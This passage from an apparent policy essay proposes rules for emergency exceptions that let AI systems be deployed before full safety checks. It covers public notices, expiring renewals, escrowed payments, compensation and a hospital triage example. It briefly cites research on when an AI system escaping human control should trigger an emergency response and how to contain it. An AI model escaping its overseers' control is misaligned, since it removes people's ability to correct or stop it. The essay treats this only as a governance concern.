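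Keeping a public list of exceptions separate from the detailed logs is meant to avoid both Britain's late PPE notices and the Norwegian override logs that were too long to review. A list of perhaps a few dozen exceptions a year is short enough to read, and reviewers can search the logs when something looks wrong.

Software can also enforce publication. Sanchez-Graells points out that under the Procurement Act 2023 a buyer can put a direct award into effect immediately, even if it has published none of the required notices. The usual pause before signing, which gives rivals time to object, does not apply. With AI, the supplier could issue an access key only after the operator has filed the notice, and the key could stop working on the expiry date. This works for models on the supplier's own servers but not for published weights, which anyone can run.

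Detailed logs are expensive to protect because they may contain medical records or reveal weak points in a network. Publishing a notice can also tell an attacker which safeguard is missing. Ackerman responds to a similar concern, that terrorists read newspapers, by arguing that much operational information loses its value within about a week. The operator could publish the basic notice within a day and withhold technical details until a fixed date. An oversight committee could see everything from the start.

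### Expiry and renewal

The exception should expire on the day the full check is due to finish, and each renewal should be harder to get than the one before. Sunset clauses have a mixed record, partly because renewal is often too easy. Ackerman tries to fix this by requiring a larger majority for each renewal.

A regulator is not a legislature, so for AI it may be better to raise the standard of evidence as well as the number of people who must agree. A first renewal could require the operator to explain why the full check is late and show that the logs contain no sign of serious harm. A second could also require two-thirds of an independent panel to agree. After that, the operator would have to finish the check or stop. These particular steps are only a suggestion, and nobody has tried them.

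Under South Africa's constitution, a majority in parliament can extend a state of emergency once, but any further extension needs 60% of the members. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a state of disaster, under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. It lasted just over two years. The government had reasonable grounds for choosing the milder power, but the case suggests that a strict voting rule works only if there is no easier way around it. With AI safety checks, the easier way is often to reclassify the system so that the check no longer applies.

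An operator could also let the exception lapse and apply for a new one the next day. Ackerman anticipates this by making a new emergency require the same majority that the old one had reached, a requirement that then falls in steps every two months. A regulator could do the same with its standards for renewal.

Rising hurdles could let a few stubborn panel members stop a system that is saving lives. A bigger worry is that people will have come to depend on the system by the time the permission runs out, as the English health service did with Palantir's software, so the threat to switch it off will no longer be credible. The operator should therefore have to practise working without the system while the exception is in force.

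### Review with money and consequences

The regulator should appoint reviewers and set aside their budget on the day it grants the exception, much as the United States created its pandemic oversight committee in the same law as the relief spending. In the calculation, the exception has an expected net benefit of £13.5 million if the full check continues, and a £500,000 review would cost less than 4% of that.

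Buyers can most easily set consequences for the supplier in the contract. Sanchez-Graells suggests that emergency buyers consider having a third party hold part of the payment in escrow and including the right to end the contract early. An AI supplier could receive the held money once its system passes the full check. Some suppliers would ask for a higher price, but that may still be cheaper than suing a bankrupt supplier. Sanchez-Graells also thinks that a specialist tribunal would be the most effective way to enforce purchasing rules in general.

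People harmed by an exception should receive compensation without having to prove that anyone was careless. Ackerman argues for this for innocent people whom the police detain after a terrorist attack. If the public gains from haste, it is fair for the public to pay those who lose by it. Budgeting for the likely payments would also make officials think about them before they grant the exception.

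The best argument against tough consequences is that frightened officials may refuse to act. Delay can also cause harm, as when a doctor waits too long for a perfect test. Reviewers should therefore protect people who followed the procedure and reported problems honestly, even if the decision turned out badly, and punish those who hid the exception or ignored a warning. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly follows this approach by not treating a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing.

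### Existing plans for AI emergencies

Governments and researchers have begun to plan for emergencies that AI itself might cause. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, describes China as the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside dangers such as earthquakes and epidemics. More detailed guidelines divide incidents into four severity levels and the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery.

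In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) think the prevention and monitoring phases need more detail. They recommend that China require leading developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. If developers could not quietly rewrite these commitments, officials would have a fixed standard to compare an exception with.

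*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, recommends that governments define in advance what would trigger their crisis powers and keep those powers under democratic control. It also recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in crisis response and preparing ways to shut models down. It bases these recommendations partly on the 2008 financial crisis and other cases in which existing institutions and expertise improved the response.

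The trigger for an emergency exception is still poorly defined. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an AI system escaping human control should set off an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses on what to do once control is lost, including how to contain the system and make infrastructure resilient enough to limit the damage.

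CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, calls on the US federal government to improve how it detects AI risks, adapts its policies and responds to incidents. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legally required incident regime for AI systems already in use. Some reporting duties already exist. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code sets a two-day reporting deadline for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, while California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But The Future Society, a non-profit, points out that "reporting is not response", and that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

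Most of this work is about stopping or containing AI, whereas an emergency exception lets people use it sooner. A government could easily need both in the same week. If it shut down a widely used model, the hospitals and banks that relied on it would want a replacement immediately, probably one that nobody had tested for their purposes. A plan for shutting models down should therefore cover who may approve replacements and on what terms.

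Wilkinson and colleagues also observe that a crisis weakens vetoes, which they see as an opportunity for international agreement. A safety check is a kind of veto, so the pressure of a crisis could remove it.

### A hospital triage model in an outbreak

Imagine a network of hospitals in the first weeks of an outbreak of a new lung disease. About 1,500 patients with the disease arrive each day, and some wait six hours for triage, in which a nurse sorts patients by urgency. A company offers a model that predicts which patients are about to get worse, but it has tested the model only on other diseases.

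The managers apply to the health regulator. They have to show that patients are deteriorating in the queue, and that neither extra staff nor a tested scoring system would solve the problem. If nurses could see everyone within half an hour, the regulator would refuse the application.

While the regulator considers the application, the hospitals run the model on real patients but hide the scores from everyone treating them, so it does not affect care. The model scores 3,000 patients in two days, and by the end of the third day 180 of them have deteriorated. It had flagged 162 of the 180, or 90%, along with 423 patients who did not get worse. Nurses who saw the flagged patients first would therefore reach 90% of those in danger after assessing less than a fifth of the queue.

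With 180 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 94%, which is precise enough to compare with a standard the regulator set before the outbreak. The test is much less precise for small groups. If an ethnic minority makes up 5% of the patients and deteriorates at the same rate, only nine of the 180 cases come from it. Catching eight of those nine would be consistent with a true rate between about 52% and almost 100%. The Epic index performed worse for some minorities, so a lower detection rate in a small group is a realistic concern, and the full check should test for it.

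The regulator grants an exception for patients with this disease only. The model may set the order in which nurses see patients, but it may not be used to send anyone home. Changing the order can still hurt people, because moving one patient up the queue moves others down. The 18 patients the model missed might have waited longer than under the old system. The regulator therefore sets a maximum wait for patients the model doesn't flag, and nurses assess patients early if they belong to groups on which the model was poorly tested, whatever their score.

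The regulator publishes the notice within a day. The log links each score to the nurse's decision and the patient's outcome. The hospitals stop using the model if it catches fewer than 80% of deteriorating patients over any three-day period. A new version of the model counts as a new system and has to pass the short check again.

Each hospital also works one randomly chosen shift a week without the model. This keeps the nurses in practice, so the hospital can still switch the model off. Because the shift is chosen at random, reviewers can also fairly compare how patients do with and without the model. Accurate predictions alone would not show that the model helps patients, since nurses might ignore them or trust them too much. Some doctors will object to withholding a tool that seems to work, but nobody will know whether it works until the full check is finished.

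The permission ends on day 30, when the company and independent testers are due to complete the full check, or earlier if the queue clears. The company receives half its fee only if the model passes the check. Independent clinicians then examine the deaths and serious delays, and patients harmed by the model's mistakes receive compensation from a fund the network set up at the start.

The regulator should still be sceptical at the outset, because the studies behind early COVID-19 prediction models were poor and give it little reason to assume that the chance of a serious defect is only 5%. It has to get that confidence from the silent test, which takes three days only if the hospitals have already agreed on the standard and connected their records. A network that starts this work after the outbreak begins could easily spend the first month on it, and the full check might be finished by then.
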